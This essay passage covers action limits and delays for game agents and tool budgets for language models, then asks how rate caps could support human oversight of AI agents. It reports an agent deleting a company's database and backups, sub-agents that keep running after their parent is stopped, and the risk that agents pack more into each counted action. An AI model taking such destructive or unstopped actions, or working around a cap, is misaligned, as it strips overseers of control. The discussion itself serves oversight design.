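It is less clear how much the delay weakened the agents. Strong players won 21 percent of their games against delayed agents, which suggests a real effect, since no team of two people beat a team of two undelayed agents in the 2018 tournament. But after twelve hours of practice, two professional games testers had won 25 percent of their games against an undelayed pair, not much below the 30 percent against delayed agents. The agents, players and conditions may have differed too much for either comparison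 to give a reliable figure.

Sony's GT Sophy, a program that races cars in the video game Gran Turismo Sport, coped with delay even better. In *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning*, Wurman, Barrett and colleagues (2022) had it choose its steering, throttle and braking ten times a second. They tried rates from 5 to 60 times a second and found no substantial gain above 10. Sophy could react within 23 to 30 milliseconds, compared with an estimated 200 to 250 milliseconds for professional athletes, so the researchers trained versions with delays of 100, 200 and 250 milliseconds. All three achieved superhuman lap times.

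A lap time mainly tests control of the car, whose immediate path is fairly predictable. At 300 kilometres an hour, the car travels about 21 metres in 250 milliseconds, but its path over that distance depends mostly on physics and on steering the agent has already chosen. Sophy also received a map of the track covering roughly the next six seconds of travel. In Smash, an opponent can begin and land an attack before a delayed agent's response takes effect, so the same delay can do much more harm there than in a time trial.

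### What later work has added

The fighting game Footsies shows this difference clearly because its rules specify how many frames each attack takes to land. In *FootsiesGym*, McDonald, Tsang and Kerr (2026) trained agents in this deliberately simple game with delays of 0 and 12 frames. Attacks take 2 to 11 frames to land, so an agent with a 12-frame delay (200 milliseconds) can't block any of them on sight and has to guess what its opponent will do. It can still punish a missed special attack, which leaves the attacker exposed for at least 29 frames.

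The delay changed the agents' strategy. Without it, they just waited for the opponent to move and then reacted. They beat a randomly acting opponent more often than the delayed agents did, but they did very badly against one that stood still, which the delayed agents beat in nearly every game. McDonald and colleagues also found that very long delays led to almost random play. A moderate delay can thus produce more varied play without changing the number of available actions.

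Research on robots has tested more directly whether delay hurts performance because of missing information. A robot often carries out one short sequence of actions while a slow network computes the next, and by the time the new sequence is ready, the robot and the objects around it have moved. *FutureRTC* (2026) reports an experiment that gave the network the true observation and robot state from the moment its actions would begin. The success rate then stayed the same at every delay tested. A real robot can't get this information in advance, so the paper's system predicts it, which adds only 3 to 4 milliseconds of computing time.

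*Learning to Act While Waiting* (2026) gives a mathematical limit on how much performance a robot loses to delay. A robot that learns under a delay of d steps falls short of the best undelayed policy by at most ω / (1 − γ^(k−d)), where k is the number of actions the robot plans at a time, γ is the weight it gives to future rewards, and ω measures how much the delay would hurt even an ideal policy. If the delay hardly hurts the ideal policy, ordinary learning methods can find a good policy. The guarantee weakens as the delay approaches the length of the planned sequence, because the denominator shrinks towards zero.

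Firoiu and colleagues expected varying delays to be much harder to handle than fixed ones. *Mind the Execution Gap* (2026) describes a growing body of work on varying delays, as well as methods that predict the state or add pending actions to what the agent observes. In one solution, from *Adaptive Reinforcement Learning for Unobservable Random Delays* (2025), the agent sends a table of candidate actions with one row for each possible arrival time, so that an action suited to the actual delay is ready when the message arrives.

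Slow agents can also play badly because they make worse decisions. Shin, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Decision Time from Decision Quality in the Real-Time Gap*, trained a small network to imitate a scripted player of the shooter Doom, and it hit its targets less often than the script. To find out why, they made the script wait for the network's answer before each decision and then ignore the answer. In three studies on one computer, waiting alone lowered the script's accuracy by 6.5 to 8.7 percentage points. The network's accuracy was a further 6.3 to 8.6 points lower because its decisions were worse.

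On a second computer, which almost never skipped a step of the game, the loss from waiting disappeared, but a loss of 5.6 points from worse decisions remained. Shin and colleagues could reduce this remaining loss by training the network on situations from its own games, labelled with the choices the script would have made. The Smash agents may have lost strength in both ways, since the delay made their actions late and made it harder to learn which actions were good.

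### Did OpenAI Five save its scarce moves?

A delay gives an agent no reason to save actions, but Dota 2 itself makes some moves scarce. After a hero uses an ability, it must wait out a cooldown before using it again. Berner and colleagues report that OpenAI Five used abilities with long cooldowns, and resources that run out, more readily than people, who tended to save them in case a better opportunity came later.

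OpenAI Five held back its abilities less than people did, which counts against the idea that trained agents generally save scarce moves for decisive moments. Saving should be more attractive with a cooldown than it was under AlphaStar's cap, because a ready ability stays ready until the hero uses it, whereas AlphaStar's unused actions soon expired.

Using an ability early can be a good choice. Suppose an ability takes two minutes to recharge. In a 45-minute game, a hero that uses it as soon as it is ready gets about 22 uses, while one that waits an extra minute each time gets 15. Waiting is better only if it makes the average use at least 50 percent or so more valuable. Human players may wait too long, and OpenAI Five may have learned better timing.

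OpenAI Five's training may also have favoured using abilities early. OpenAI gave less weight to rewards further in the future, and during one training run it lengthened the half-life of that weight from 46 seconds to five minutes. A reward one minute away counted for about 40 percent as much as an immediate one before the change and 87 percent after it. The program also earned rewards for kills and gold, as well as for winning. Berner and colleagues based their description of its style on players' comments, not on measurements of how long it held each ability, and they caution that the style is hard to analyse rigorously.

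GT Sophy likewise acted early where a patient driver might have waited. Wurman and colleagues observed that it took the first chance to pass on a straight, sometimes leaving the opponent enough room to pass it back. It also tried hard to overtake cars that were about to serve a penalty, when a strategic human driver might wait for them to slow down. This also suggests that agents act early rather than save their actions, but the evidence is weaker because passing isn't scarce like an ability with a cooldown, and Sophy's training rewarded gaining ground on opponents.

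A cooldown is like a rolling window that allows one use, but it applies to only one ability. While that ability reloads, the hero can still move, attack and use its other abilities. OpenAI Five therefore had to choose between using an ability now and saving it for later. AlphaStar's cap made different kinds of action compete for the same allowance, but holding back an ability in Dota doesn't give the hero an extra action of any other kind.

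## Do newer agents ration their actions when the number is limited?

Newer agents don't reliably ration their actions, even when they know how many they have left. In one experiment, a language model made about the same number of web searches whether its limit was 30 or 100. In another, strong models often overspent although they could see their remaining budget. The best current models finish unfamiliar games in about half as many moves as people, but they seem to do this by working out the rules, and they would probably use few moves even without a limit.

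Whether an agent rations its actions depends largely on how developers introduce the limit. They can train the agent under the limit, as DeepMind did with AlphaStar, which gives it practice in deciding what to leave out. They can also tell an agent that is already trained about the limit and let it work out what to do. If they don't tell it, it has no reason to change its behaviour before the limit stops it.

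### Agents that choose how long to hold an action

Before AlphaStar chose how long to wait between actions, a system for playing Atari games made a similar choice. *Learning to Repeat* (Sharma, Lakshminarayanan and Ravindran, 2017) introduced FiGAR, which chose both an action and how many steps to repeat it, from 1 to 30. FiGAR outscored the same learning algorithm without the choice of repeat length in 26 of 33 games.

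FiGAR mostly chose short repeats, but it could learn to time longer ones. In Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, FiGAR waited for a car to pass and then repeated its next moves for longer. It could not break off a repeat, so a long one was risky whenever something unexpected might happen. Both systems trained for 100 million decisions, but FiGAR probably saw more of each game in that time, which may explain part of its advantage.

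Nguyen, Driessens and Soemers (2026), in *For How Long Should We Be Punching?*, gave the same kind of choice to agents playing Street Fighter II, a fighting game that runs at 60 frames a second. Each agent played as Ryu and saw only the screen. It trained for 10 million steps against another Ryu, which the game's scripted program controlled at eight difficulty levels.

Some agents decided at a fixed interval of 4 to 60 frames, some decided at random intervals, and some chose the interval themselves. Between decisions, an agent continued its last action. Most of the agents that chose their own interval picked it separately from the action, but one picked both as a single choice. After training, each agent played 100 games against the same scripted Ryu. The margins of error on their win rates range from about 3 to 9 percentage points.

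| Timing of decisions | Frames between decisions | Games won |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 4 | 74% |
| Fixed | 8 | 89% |
| Fixed | 16 | 100% |
| Fixed | 60 | 100% |
| Random | 4 to 8 | 79% |
| Random | 4 to 16 | 80% |
| Agent's choice | 4 to 8 | 77% |
| Agent's choice | 4 to 16 | 83% |
| Agent's choice | 4 to 16, or 32 | 100% |
| Agent's choice, combined with the action | 4 to 8 | 69% |

An agent that made one decision a second won every game. Agents that chose the interval between their decisions, from 4 to 16 frames, did about as well as agents with random intervals in the same range, so choosing the interval brought no clear benefit.

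The agents that could choose the interval between their decisions mostly picked long ones. Nguyen and colleagues found no apparent relation between the interval and either distance from the opponent or remaining health, though they had expected shorter intervals when the agents were near the opponent or about to lose.

The most likely reason is that the opponents were scripted. A script follows fixed rules, so if one attack beats it, an agent can win by repeating that attack and gains nothing from watching what the opponent does. Long intervals also make such an attack easier to learn, much as holding each action for longer helped the agents of Metelli and colleagues. In the earlier model of how an agent should allocate a budget, this means an extra decision was worth almost nothing at any moment, so the agent had no reason to spend more decisions at one moment than at another.

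The agents' behaviour supports this explanation. They repeated a small set of moves, and when Nguyen and colleagues moved an agent on to new opponents, the combination it used most changed with the opponent. Agents trained only against Ryu did badly against 11 other characters. On average, the fixed-interval agents won between 7 and 14 percent of these games, the best agent with learned timing won 25 percent, and an agent with random intervals of 4 to 16 frames won the most, at 33 percent. Yet agents trained from scratch against any one of these characters could beat it every time, so each script seems to have its own weakness.

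Two details of the training may also have favoured long intervals, if each of the 10 million steps was one decision. An agent with a 60-frame interval would have trained on 15 times as much fighting as one with a 4-frame interval. The training also reduced the weight of future rewards by 6 percent at each step, so a reward 11 decisions away would have counted about half as much as an immediate one. Eleven decisions take three-quarters of a second at the short interval and 11 seconds at the long one, so agents with the short interval would have learned to give little weight to rewards beyond the next blow.

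Neither study limited the number of decisions, so the agents had no need to ration them. Both studies show that an agent can learn when to act, and the Street Fighter results show that an agent may ignore the state of the game if its opponents let it.

### Counting moves in ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of games that measures how few actions a player needs. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that makes tests of AI, describes it in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and has at most seven kinds of action: five keys, an undo and a cell selection. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. The games are turn-based, so reaction speed doesn't matter. Only moves in the game count as actions, and a model can reason for any length of time between them.

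The foundation had ten members of the public try each game. The baseline for a level is roughly the median number of actions among the people who completed it. An agent's score for the level is the baseline divided by the agent's action count, with the result squared. If the baseline is 10 actions, an agent that takes 20 scores 25 percent, and one that takes 100 scores 1 percent. Later levels count for more in the overall game score.

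To save money, the foundation also stops an agent once it has used five times the median number of actions humans took on a level. It argues that this has a negligible effect on scores, because finishing a level with that many actions would earn only 4 percent.

That is true of the level itself, but an agent has to complete the levels in order, so the cutoff can be severe for one that explores a lot at first and then plays well. Suppose an agent needs six times the human count on the first of five levels, while it works out the rules, and would then match people on the other four. It would score about 94 percent for the game without the limit, but the limit stops it on the first level and it scores zero.

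The prompt that the foundation published in April 2026 tells the model that it is playing a game and that its goal is to win. It doesn't mention the action limit or that the score depends on the number of actions, so a model with this prompt reaches the limit without warning.

Scores rose quickly. At launch, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 0.5 percent, the best of four leading models. OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.5, scored 0.43 percent, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. In July, ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reported a new high of 30.2 percent. The latest scores in ARC Prize's *Results*, from November, are 100 percent for GPT-6.2, 99.1 percent for Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.7 percent for Claude Fable 5.2. ARC Prize bases each score on a single run, so the differences among these three mean little. Several other recent models, including Claude Haiku 5.5, still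 score below 6 percent.

The leading models need few actions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* analyses a model that scored 99.9 percent in September. In a closely related run, Astra took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels, and 51.7 percent fewer per level on average, so it would rarely have come near a limit of five times the human median.

Astra's efficiency probably came from understanding the games. It wrote compact notes on where objects were and how they interacted, and planned whole sequences of moves before making them. A player who knows the rules can plan a short route whether or not its actions are counted. ARC Prize found a pattern close to all or nothing, in which the leading models use about as many actions as people once they have worked out the rules. Before launch, it had expected AI models to solve games with far more exploration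 than people.

Memory also made a large difference. ARC Prize tests models with two kinds of harness, the software that passes the game to the model and the model's moves back. The standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep, while the other also preserves its reasoning between moves. Astra's best score was 62.7 percent with the standard harness and 99.9 percent with the other. The Decoder reported a similar effect for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, which scored only 7.8 percent in an official harness that discarded its reasoning after every action. An agent that forgets what it learned from a move may have to use another move to relearn it.

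### Telling an agent that moves are scarce

Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, did tell agents about a limit. The agents were OpenAI models that could write and run code while playing the 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games. Their instructions were to use as few moves as possible because each one consumed "a limited step budget", but they weren't told its size. The software stopped a game if an agent reached 1,500 actions on one level.

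Three of the four sets of runs with GPT-5.6 Sol completed all 183 levels. Each took between 7,758 and 10,111 actions, 41 to 55 percent fewer than the human baseline of 17,135. The games were public before OpenAI released the model, so some of them may have been in its training data.

Every agent in the study received the warning about the budget, so the results don't show what difference the warning made. Astra's 51.7 percent saving falls in the same range, although the foundation's published prompt had no such warning. The two tests used different models and partly different games, but comparing them gives no evidence that the warning made the agents use fewer actions.

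Rodionov's agents could take fewer actions by doing more computing. One version only had to keep written notes about the game. Another had to write a program that simulated the game, check it against everything seen so far, and use it to try out plans. At the highest reasoning setting, the simulator version took 23 percent fewer actions than the notes version but used 3.4 times as much computing, by Rodionov's measure. A limit on actions doesn't restrict this kind of preparation, and an agent with a good simulator can catch many of its mistakes before acting on them.

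Despite the warning, in one run an agent using the older GPT-5.5 spent 1,008 actions on a level for which the human baseline was 61. The foundation's own limit would have stopped it at 305. Rodionov had to discard that set of runs because the computer restarted partway through, but included the case as an example of "tunnel vision", in which an agent persists with a wrong idea about the game.

Rodionov then changed the software that ran the games. When an agent lost and had used more than 50 further actions on a level, the software sent it a message asking what it might have missed. The score with GPT-5.5 rose from 74.8 to 82.0 percent, though the new version also had a faster connection to the game. The agents that completed every level with GPT-5.6 Sol also had this help, so they may have used few actions partly because an outside program counted their actions and intervened when they were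 stuck.

### Budgets for tool calls

Language models also act through tools, such as a web search or a database query. Developers may limit the number of calls because each one can cost money. These limits usually cover a whole task, so an agent can save calls for later. Saving makes more sense here than it did for AlphaStar, whose unused actions expired within seconds.

A larger budget alone may change very little. In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025), Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro answered questions with a standard method that alternates reasoning and tool calls. It averaged 13.77 searches with a budget of 30 and 14.24 with a budget of 100, and its accuracy barely changed. The paper attributes this to the model making its usual searches and stopping once it had a plausible answer, regardless of how much budget remained.

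On average, though, the model used less than half of even the smaller budget, so neither limit can have had much effect on most questions. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the model underuses a generous budget than that it fails to ration a tight one. In the same study, agents that took account of their budget performed better, which the paper attributes to better decisions about how to use each call rather than to more calls.

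Developers can tell a model about its budget in more or less helpful ways. *To Call or Not to Call* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model has $10,000 to spend on searches while it answers 500 questions. The price of a search varies from nothing to the entire budget. At $100 a search, the model can afford 100, or one for every five questions. One version of the prompt states how many searches are left, while the other gives the price, the total budget and the number of searches so far, and the model has to work out how many remain. A model that rations well should search less as the price rises, and keep its searches for questions it can't answer from memory.

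*Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gave models tasks with a fixed budget and tools with different prices. Strong models frequently overspent, even though they were told their remaining budget after every call. They retried failed calls and explored dead ends, much as Rodionov's agent did with its 1,008 moves.

Knowing how many actions remain may not be enough because an agent also has to judge how many the rest of the task will take. Ten remaining calls are plenty if the answer is two searches away, but too few if the agent has misunderstood the question. An agent that misjudges its progress will also misjudge how many actions it can spare, even if it knows how many are left.

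*BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of judgment in five leading agents across four environments. At each step of a task, an agent had to give a lower and an upper estimate of the budget it still needed, and to raise an alert if it was unlikely to finish. Agents that were better at the tasks were not necessarily better at judging their budgets; the correlation was only about 0.35. If the relation is linear, differences in ability account for about 12 percent of the variance in budget awareness. The figure is rough because there were so few agents, but it gives little reason to expect that more capable models will learn to budget without further effort.

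### Does training under the limit work better?

Lin and colleagues also found that training can improve budget awareness. This fits earlier results from games and simulated driving, in which agents penalized for each action during training learned to act mainly where it mattered most.

An agent needs experience or good judgment to estimate the value of each action, even when its prompt states how many it has. Training under a limit provides that experience because the agent repeatedly encounters the effects of running short. This may be why AlphaStar lost almost no strength when DeepMind trained it with half its normal allowance, while language models with a visible balance still overspent. The comparison is loose because the tasks have little in common and AlphaStar's software enforced its cap automatically.

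An agent could learn to predict that it will run out of calls and still make the same calls. To find out whether training changes how an agent uses its calls, researchers would need to run three versions of the same model on the same tasks with the same limit: one trained under the limit, one only told about it and one told nothing. They could then compare which calls each version left out. The limit would have to be tight, because a model that normally makes 14 searches has little reason to cut any under a limit of 30.

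For real-time games, Nguyen and colleagues suggest limiting the number of decisions an agent can make per game or per second, so that it has to choose carefully when to use them. They also recommend opponents stronger than the game's scripted ones. Without them, an agent could again win by repeating one attack, and even a very tight limit would give it no reason to save decisions for when it is in danger.

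## How does a cap for human oversight differ from a cap for fair play?

A fairness cap keeps an agent from acting faster than a top player, while an oversight cap has to keep it slow enough for a person to notice, judge and stop what it does. The oversight cap is by far the stricter of the two. If a reviewer needed ten seconds for each action, it would take 44 people to check everything AlphaStar's 2019 cap allowed. The games are still useful for learning how to count actions and over what period, but they provide little evidence of how much such a strict limit would reduce an agent's performance.

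### Two different standards

In a match, the person and the agent do the same job, giving orders, so DeepMind could base its cap on how fast people play. An overseer instead has to work out the purpose of an action they did not choose and then decide whether to allow it, which usually takes longer than giving the order. A professional who plays at 600 APM takes ten actions a second, but could not check ten of someone else's in that time.

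Overloading an opponent's attention is good play in StarCraft. At work, however, oversight has failed if an agent outruns its overseer, even if a fast human worker could have matched the agent's pace.

According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, a 2026 analysis of catastrophic failures, a reviewer has real control only if they have usable evidence, enough time to weigh it, permission to step in, and the ability to change the result. If any of these is missing, approval is largely a formality, and a cap can supply only the time.

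Extra time may not improve human review. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that agents produce intermediate steps faster than people can meaningfully review them, and that overseeing automation wears down the attention and skill that oversight requires. People who approve one routine request after another stop reading closely (approval fatigue), and they get worse at stepping in when a system rarely needs correcting. A cap that lets through one request a minute, nearly all of them harmless, could give a reviewer enough time but still leave them bored. The paper recommends deliberate pauses at well-chosen points, training in the signs of fatigue, and rotating reviewers.

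A lower rate should still help when reviewers are overloaded. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026), which covers the design of software built around AI agents, warns that review quality can fall when approval requests come too often or under time pressure.

### What recent guidance asks for

Several governments now recommend rate limits for AI agents, but mostly for reasons other than giving reviewers time. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with cyber security agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, warns that agents can outpace human monitoring. But it recommends rate limits to interrupt long-running tasks and disrupt malicious activity.

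The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Use of Agentic Artificial Intelligence* advises putting data and rate limits on agents to prevent improper use. It separately advises departments to plan how much oversight they need, how to resource it and how to deal with reviewers' fatigue. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's digital regulator, IMDA, recommends rate limits to prevent excessive use of tools. IMDA considers continuous human oversight of every agent workflow impractical at scale.

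None of these recommendations gives a number or ties the limit to the time a reviewer needs. An organisation could follow them by setting a limit of thousands of calls a minute, which might protect a database from overload but would not help the people checking the agent.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, contains the closest match to an oversight cap. It advises organisations to set a maximum sustainable load for each reviewer, at each level of risk and over a stated period. If requests exceed that load, the system must add delay, pause low-priority agents or bring in more reviewers. The limit therefore depends on how many reviewers are available, so the same agent could run faster with ten reviewers than with two.

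Practitioners have proposed delays as well as rate limits. AI Design Patterns' *Time-Delayed Execution* describes a visible countdown of five seconds, 30 seconds or several minutes before a high-impact action, during which a person can cancel with one click. The software maker Authensor says its rate limiter ensures that a human always has time to notice a problem. In IT Brew's *How an AI pro puts handbrakes on agentic decisions* (2025), Richard Bownes, a chief data scientist at the consultancy Valtech, recommends "handbrakes" that slow an agent's decisions. These are professional opinions and product descriptions, not experimental results.

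In the United States, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced a bill in July 2026 that would make slowing an AI system an emergency measure. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require developers to stay able to stop running a model and to cut off users who pose a risk. The office's summary adds the ability to "throttle" a system and describes a graduated response, from a slowdown to a full shutdown. This slowdown would begin only after an incident, whereas an oversight cap applies all the time. The bill has not passed. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported in late November that Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before newly elected members take their seats.

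Other proposals avoid slowing the whole agent. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) takes the view that people cannot approve every action as agents carry out longer tasks. It recommends human decisions at defined points, chosen by how risky and reversible an action is. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) proposes holding back only the action that needs approval and the steps that depend on it. If an agent is preparing ten letters and one needs a person's approval, it can carry on with the other nine. The aim is to prevent review bottlenecks, which might lead organisations to cut back on oversight.

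### How many reviewers would an agent need?

If people check every action, the number of reviewers needed is the number of actions per minute times the seconds each review takes, divided by 60.

Ten seconds per review is an assumption. It's enough time to read a short request but not to investigate it, and it may well be too short. *Rate Limiting and Throttle*, marcelaldecoa's guide for software developers, describes reviewers who receive 50 items in five minutes, or one every six seconds, and approve them all without proper review.

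A reviewer who spent ten seconds on each action would need 220 seconds to check a full burst of 22 actions, which AlphaStar could complete in five seconds or less. The table gives the same calculation for AlphaStar's average pace online and for the lower caps that DeepMind tested.

| Pace | Actions per minute | Reviewers needed | Time per action with one reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaStar's full cap | 264 | 44 | 0.23 seconds |
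| AlphaStar's average pace | 162 | 27 | 0.37 seconds |
| 50% cap | 132 | 22 | 0.45 seconds |
| 25% cap | 66 | 11 | 0.91 seconds |
| 10% cap | 26.4 | 4.4 | 2.3 seconds |
| Limit for one reviewer | 6 | 1 | 10 seconds |

One reviewer could check six actions a minute, about 2 percent of AlphaStar's cap. The lowest nonzero cap DeepMind tested was 10 percent of the full cap, which made the agent much weaker and would still keep more than four reviewers busy. At the full cap, one reviewer would have 0.23 seconds for each action, slightly less than people typically take to react in laboratory tests.

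These figures assume that reviewers never take a break or lose concentration. If they could review properly for only half of each shift, the figures would double. However, it makes little sense to review a strategy game one click at a time. A reviewer who took a minute to judge 22 related actions as a single plan could cover 22 actions a minute instead of six, though this is still only 8 percent of AlphaStar's cap. One person could also keep up with the full cap by checking only one action in 44.

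A burst of new items can cause long waits for review even when the average workload is within reviewers' capacity. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a proposal for reviewing AI output in fields where errors have serious consequences, gives the backlog at the end of a period as max(0, Q + A − K), where Q is the review time already waiting, A is the review time that new items need and K is the time reviewers have in that period.

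Suppose one reviewer works without breaks and takes ten seconds to check each action. A burst of 22 actions creates 220 seconds of work, which the reviewer finishes during the fourth minute if the agent does little else in the meantime. But an agent that steadily takes seven actions a minute, one more than the reviewer can check, adds ten seconds to the backlog every minute. After eight hours, the reviewer is 80 minutes behind.

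*Flow-by-Flow* proves that the backlog grows without limit if the average load stays above K. It also proves that the backlog never grows by more than B if the load over every run of periods exceeds the reviewers' capacity by at most B. An oversight cap therefore needs a limit on the average rate, which reviewers must be able to sustain, and a limit on bursts, which determines the longest wait. DeepMind's December 2018 cap suited this purpose in limiting actions over both short and long windows, but the limits were far too high for human review.

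Even under a very low rate limit, an action can take effect before anyone reviews it. An agent limited to six actions a minute could take all six in the first second, before anyone had read the first one. To prevent harm, the software has to hold each action until a reviewer approves or rejects it. The rate limit then keeps the queue of held actions short.

If nobody responds to a cancellable countdown, the action goes ahead, so a 30-second countdown offers protection only if somebody is watching during those 30 seconds. By contrast, IMDA recommends that the system deny the action by default when the approval process fails, for example because supervisors are unreachable.

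### Reaction delays and review delays

The delays in the games lasted a fraction of a second. A ten-second review is 46 times as long as OpenAI Five's average reaction time of 217 milliseconds.

Some reviews take much longer. Alex Goryachev (2026) reports that OpenAI's internal process for misaligned behaviour gives staff 30 minutes to verify an automated alert. An agent that kept running at AlphaStar's cap could take 7,920 actions in that time, and one person would need 22 hours to check them all at ten seconds each.

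An agent couldn't play StarCraft with delays of minutes, because a fight can be over in seconds and a whole game lasts about ten minutes. The fighting-game agents that coped with slower reactions did so by predicting the next fraction of a second. Their results can't show how an agent would cope with a half-hour wait.

Outside games, a long wait sometimes does no harm beyond the lost time. A draft contract will be the same after half an hour, but a share price or a failing server may not be. *AI Agents Under EU Law* recommends that once a reviewer has decided on an action, the system should check everything that depends on it against current data before going ahead. The delayed game agents had a similar problem, because the situation might have changed by the time their actions took effect. They could only predict the change, whereas an agent that has waited for approval can check the current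 situation before acting.

### What carries over from the games

Korzekwa found that AlphaStar's average action rate hid bursts in its games against MaNa. This matters for oversight if agents at work also act in bursts, because the backlog formula shows that bursts make review harder. Authensor describes an agent that tried to install the same software package 47 times in under three seconds because it could not detect a network error. A limit of 60 actions an hour would have let every attempt through. This is one vendor's anecdote, but retry loops are common enough in software that other agents almost certainly act in bursts too. This agent sped up because something had gone wrong, whereas AlphaStar probably did so because there was more to do.

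How a cap counts actions matters even more outside games. Under a rule that ignores repeats, as AlphaStar's 2019 cap did, 47 identical attempts to install a package might count as one. A cap also limits only what it counts, so an agent may be able to do more with each counted action. StarCraft's interface limits how much one order can achieve, but an agent that writes code can put a thousand changes into a single script. The Government of Canada warns that a small mistake can quickly escalate into mass emails or bulk updates. An oversight cap would work better if it counted effects, such as records changed or people contacted, although these are harder to measure than calls.

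A designer also has to decide which harmless actions to count. Looking around the map used up part of AlphaStar's 2019 action allowance. If an oversight cap counts checking work and asking questions, the agent has a reason to do less of both. Exempting these actions would avoid the problem, as long as they have no side effects and the questions don't overload the reviewers.

The finding that a moderate cap may hurt performance only slightly holds only if some of the agent's actions are nearly worthless, the agent drops those first, and the cap is loose enough to spare the valuable ones. AlphaStar seems to have met these conditions at half its normal cap. Language-model agents also waste actions, but they don't reliably cut the waste when their budget is tight. And if one person has to check every action, the cap will be far too low to count as moderate.

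The effect of a cap also depends on the kind of work. In a StarCraft battle, a few orders may be worth more than all the others together. An agent that processes invoices gets about the same value from each invoice, so if the cap is what limits it, halving the cap halves its output. AlphaStar's slower agents lost games, but an invoice agent has no opponent to take advantage of its slowness, so it would only finish later.

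A cap imposed during training can change what an agent learns, in games or elsewhere, because training reinforces whatever works under the cap. AlphaStar's ablation is good evidence that the cap affected how strong an agent became. It is less clear what an agent would learn under an oversight cap. If the cap counts calls, training could favour agents that pack more into each call. Reviewers would then see fewer requests, but each would be larger and harder to judge. This is speculation, because Vinyals and colleagues did not publish how their capped agents used their actions.

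### Where the comparison breaks down

StarCraft has fixed rules, so DeepMind knew in advance all of the several hundred types of order AlphaStar could give. Reid and colleagues point out that nobody can list everything a general-purpose agent might do, which makes it harder to decide what a cap should count. Games also end, and a mistake in one match does no damage in the next. An agent at work may keep going for days, and *Regulating AI Agents*, a 2026 legal analysis, warns that some of its actions may be irreversible.

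A StarCraft player gives thousands of commands in a game, and a single one usually matters little. A rate limit suits this kind of activity because the effects build up gradually. It doesn't protect against a single high-impact action. Even a cap of one action an hour would have allowed the call that, according to the newsletter NextGen Operator, deleted a company's database and its backups in nine seconds. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners therefore recommend human approval before any high-impact action, whatever the agent's pace.

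AlphaStar played one match at a time against one opponent, and OpenAI Five controlled only five heroes. A company may run hundreds of agents that share the same few reviewers. Ten agents that each stay within six actions a minute would together need ten reviewers, so an oversight cap has to apply to their combined actions. Agents can also start sub-agents, which may keep running after someone stops the agent that launched them. To contain the damage if that happens, Reid and colleagues recommend platform-wide limits on how many sub-agents run and how often they make calls.

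DeepMind trained AlphaStar to win, giving it a reward of 1 for a win and a penalty of 1 for a loss, with additional rewards and penalties to keep its play close to human strategies. It was not rewarded for being easy to follow or for pausing when it was unsure. Developers can train other agents for both, and an agent that stops to ask before a risky step may need a looser cap. AlphaStar's behaviour under a cap is therefore a poor guide to how such an agent would behave.

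### Is the game evidence worth using?

There is a good case for ignoring the game evidence. None of the experiments included a reviewer. The researchers measured how often agents won, not how many mistakes a person caught, so their results can't show that any cap makes oversight work. DeepMind also tested nothing between zero and 10 percent of AlphaStar's cap, the range where a single reviewer's limit falls. The lessons that carry over best, about averages and counting rules, follow from arithmetic, so a careful designer could reach them without the game results. Those results could even mislead someone who sees how little performance AlphaStar lost at half its cap and concludes that oversight would reduce performance just as little.

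The best argument for using the evidence is that designers do not reliably predict what a cap will allow. DeepMind had a well-defined game, statistics on human play and expert advice, yet its first cap let AlphaStar fight faster than professionals seem able to. An organisation that sets a rate limit for office agents faces a much less well-defined problem and probably has no comparable statistics. AlphaStar's ablation is also unusual because DeepMind trained otherwise similar agents under a range of caps. In much of the research on language-model agents, researchers instead give a model a budget after training and observe what it does.

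The game evidence is thus more useful for finding flaws in a cap's design than for estimating how much work the cap would prevent. To set an oversight cap, an organisation still needs to know how many mistakes reviewers catch at different speeds. Reid and colleagues suggest planting known errors among the actions reviewers check, then comparing what they catch under a normal workload with what they catch when they have plenty of time. An organisation could repeat this with the same agent at several speeds and record how much work the agent completes at each.

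IMDA suggests measuring how quickly reviewers respond and how often they reject or change an action. These measures are easier to collect but harder to interpret. A reviewer who rejects almost nothing may be rubber-stamping, or may be overseeing an agent that rarely makes mistakes. Planted errors can distinguish between the two. They could also show that a cap is too low, if reviewers with very little to do miss errors they would have caught at a busier pace.
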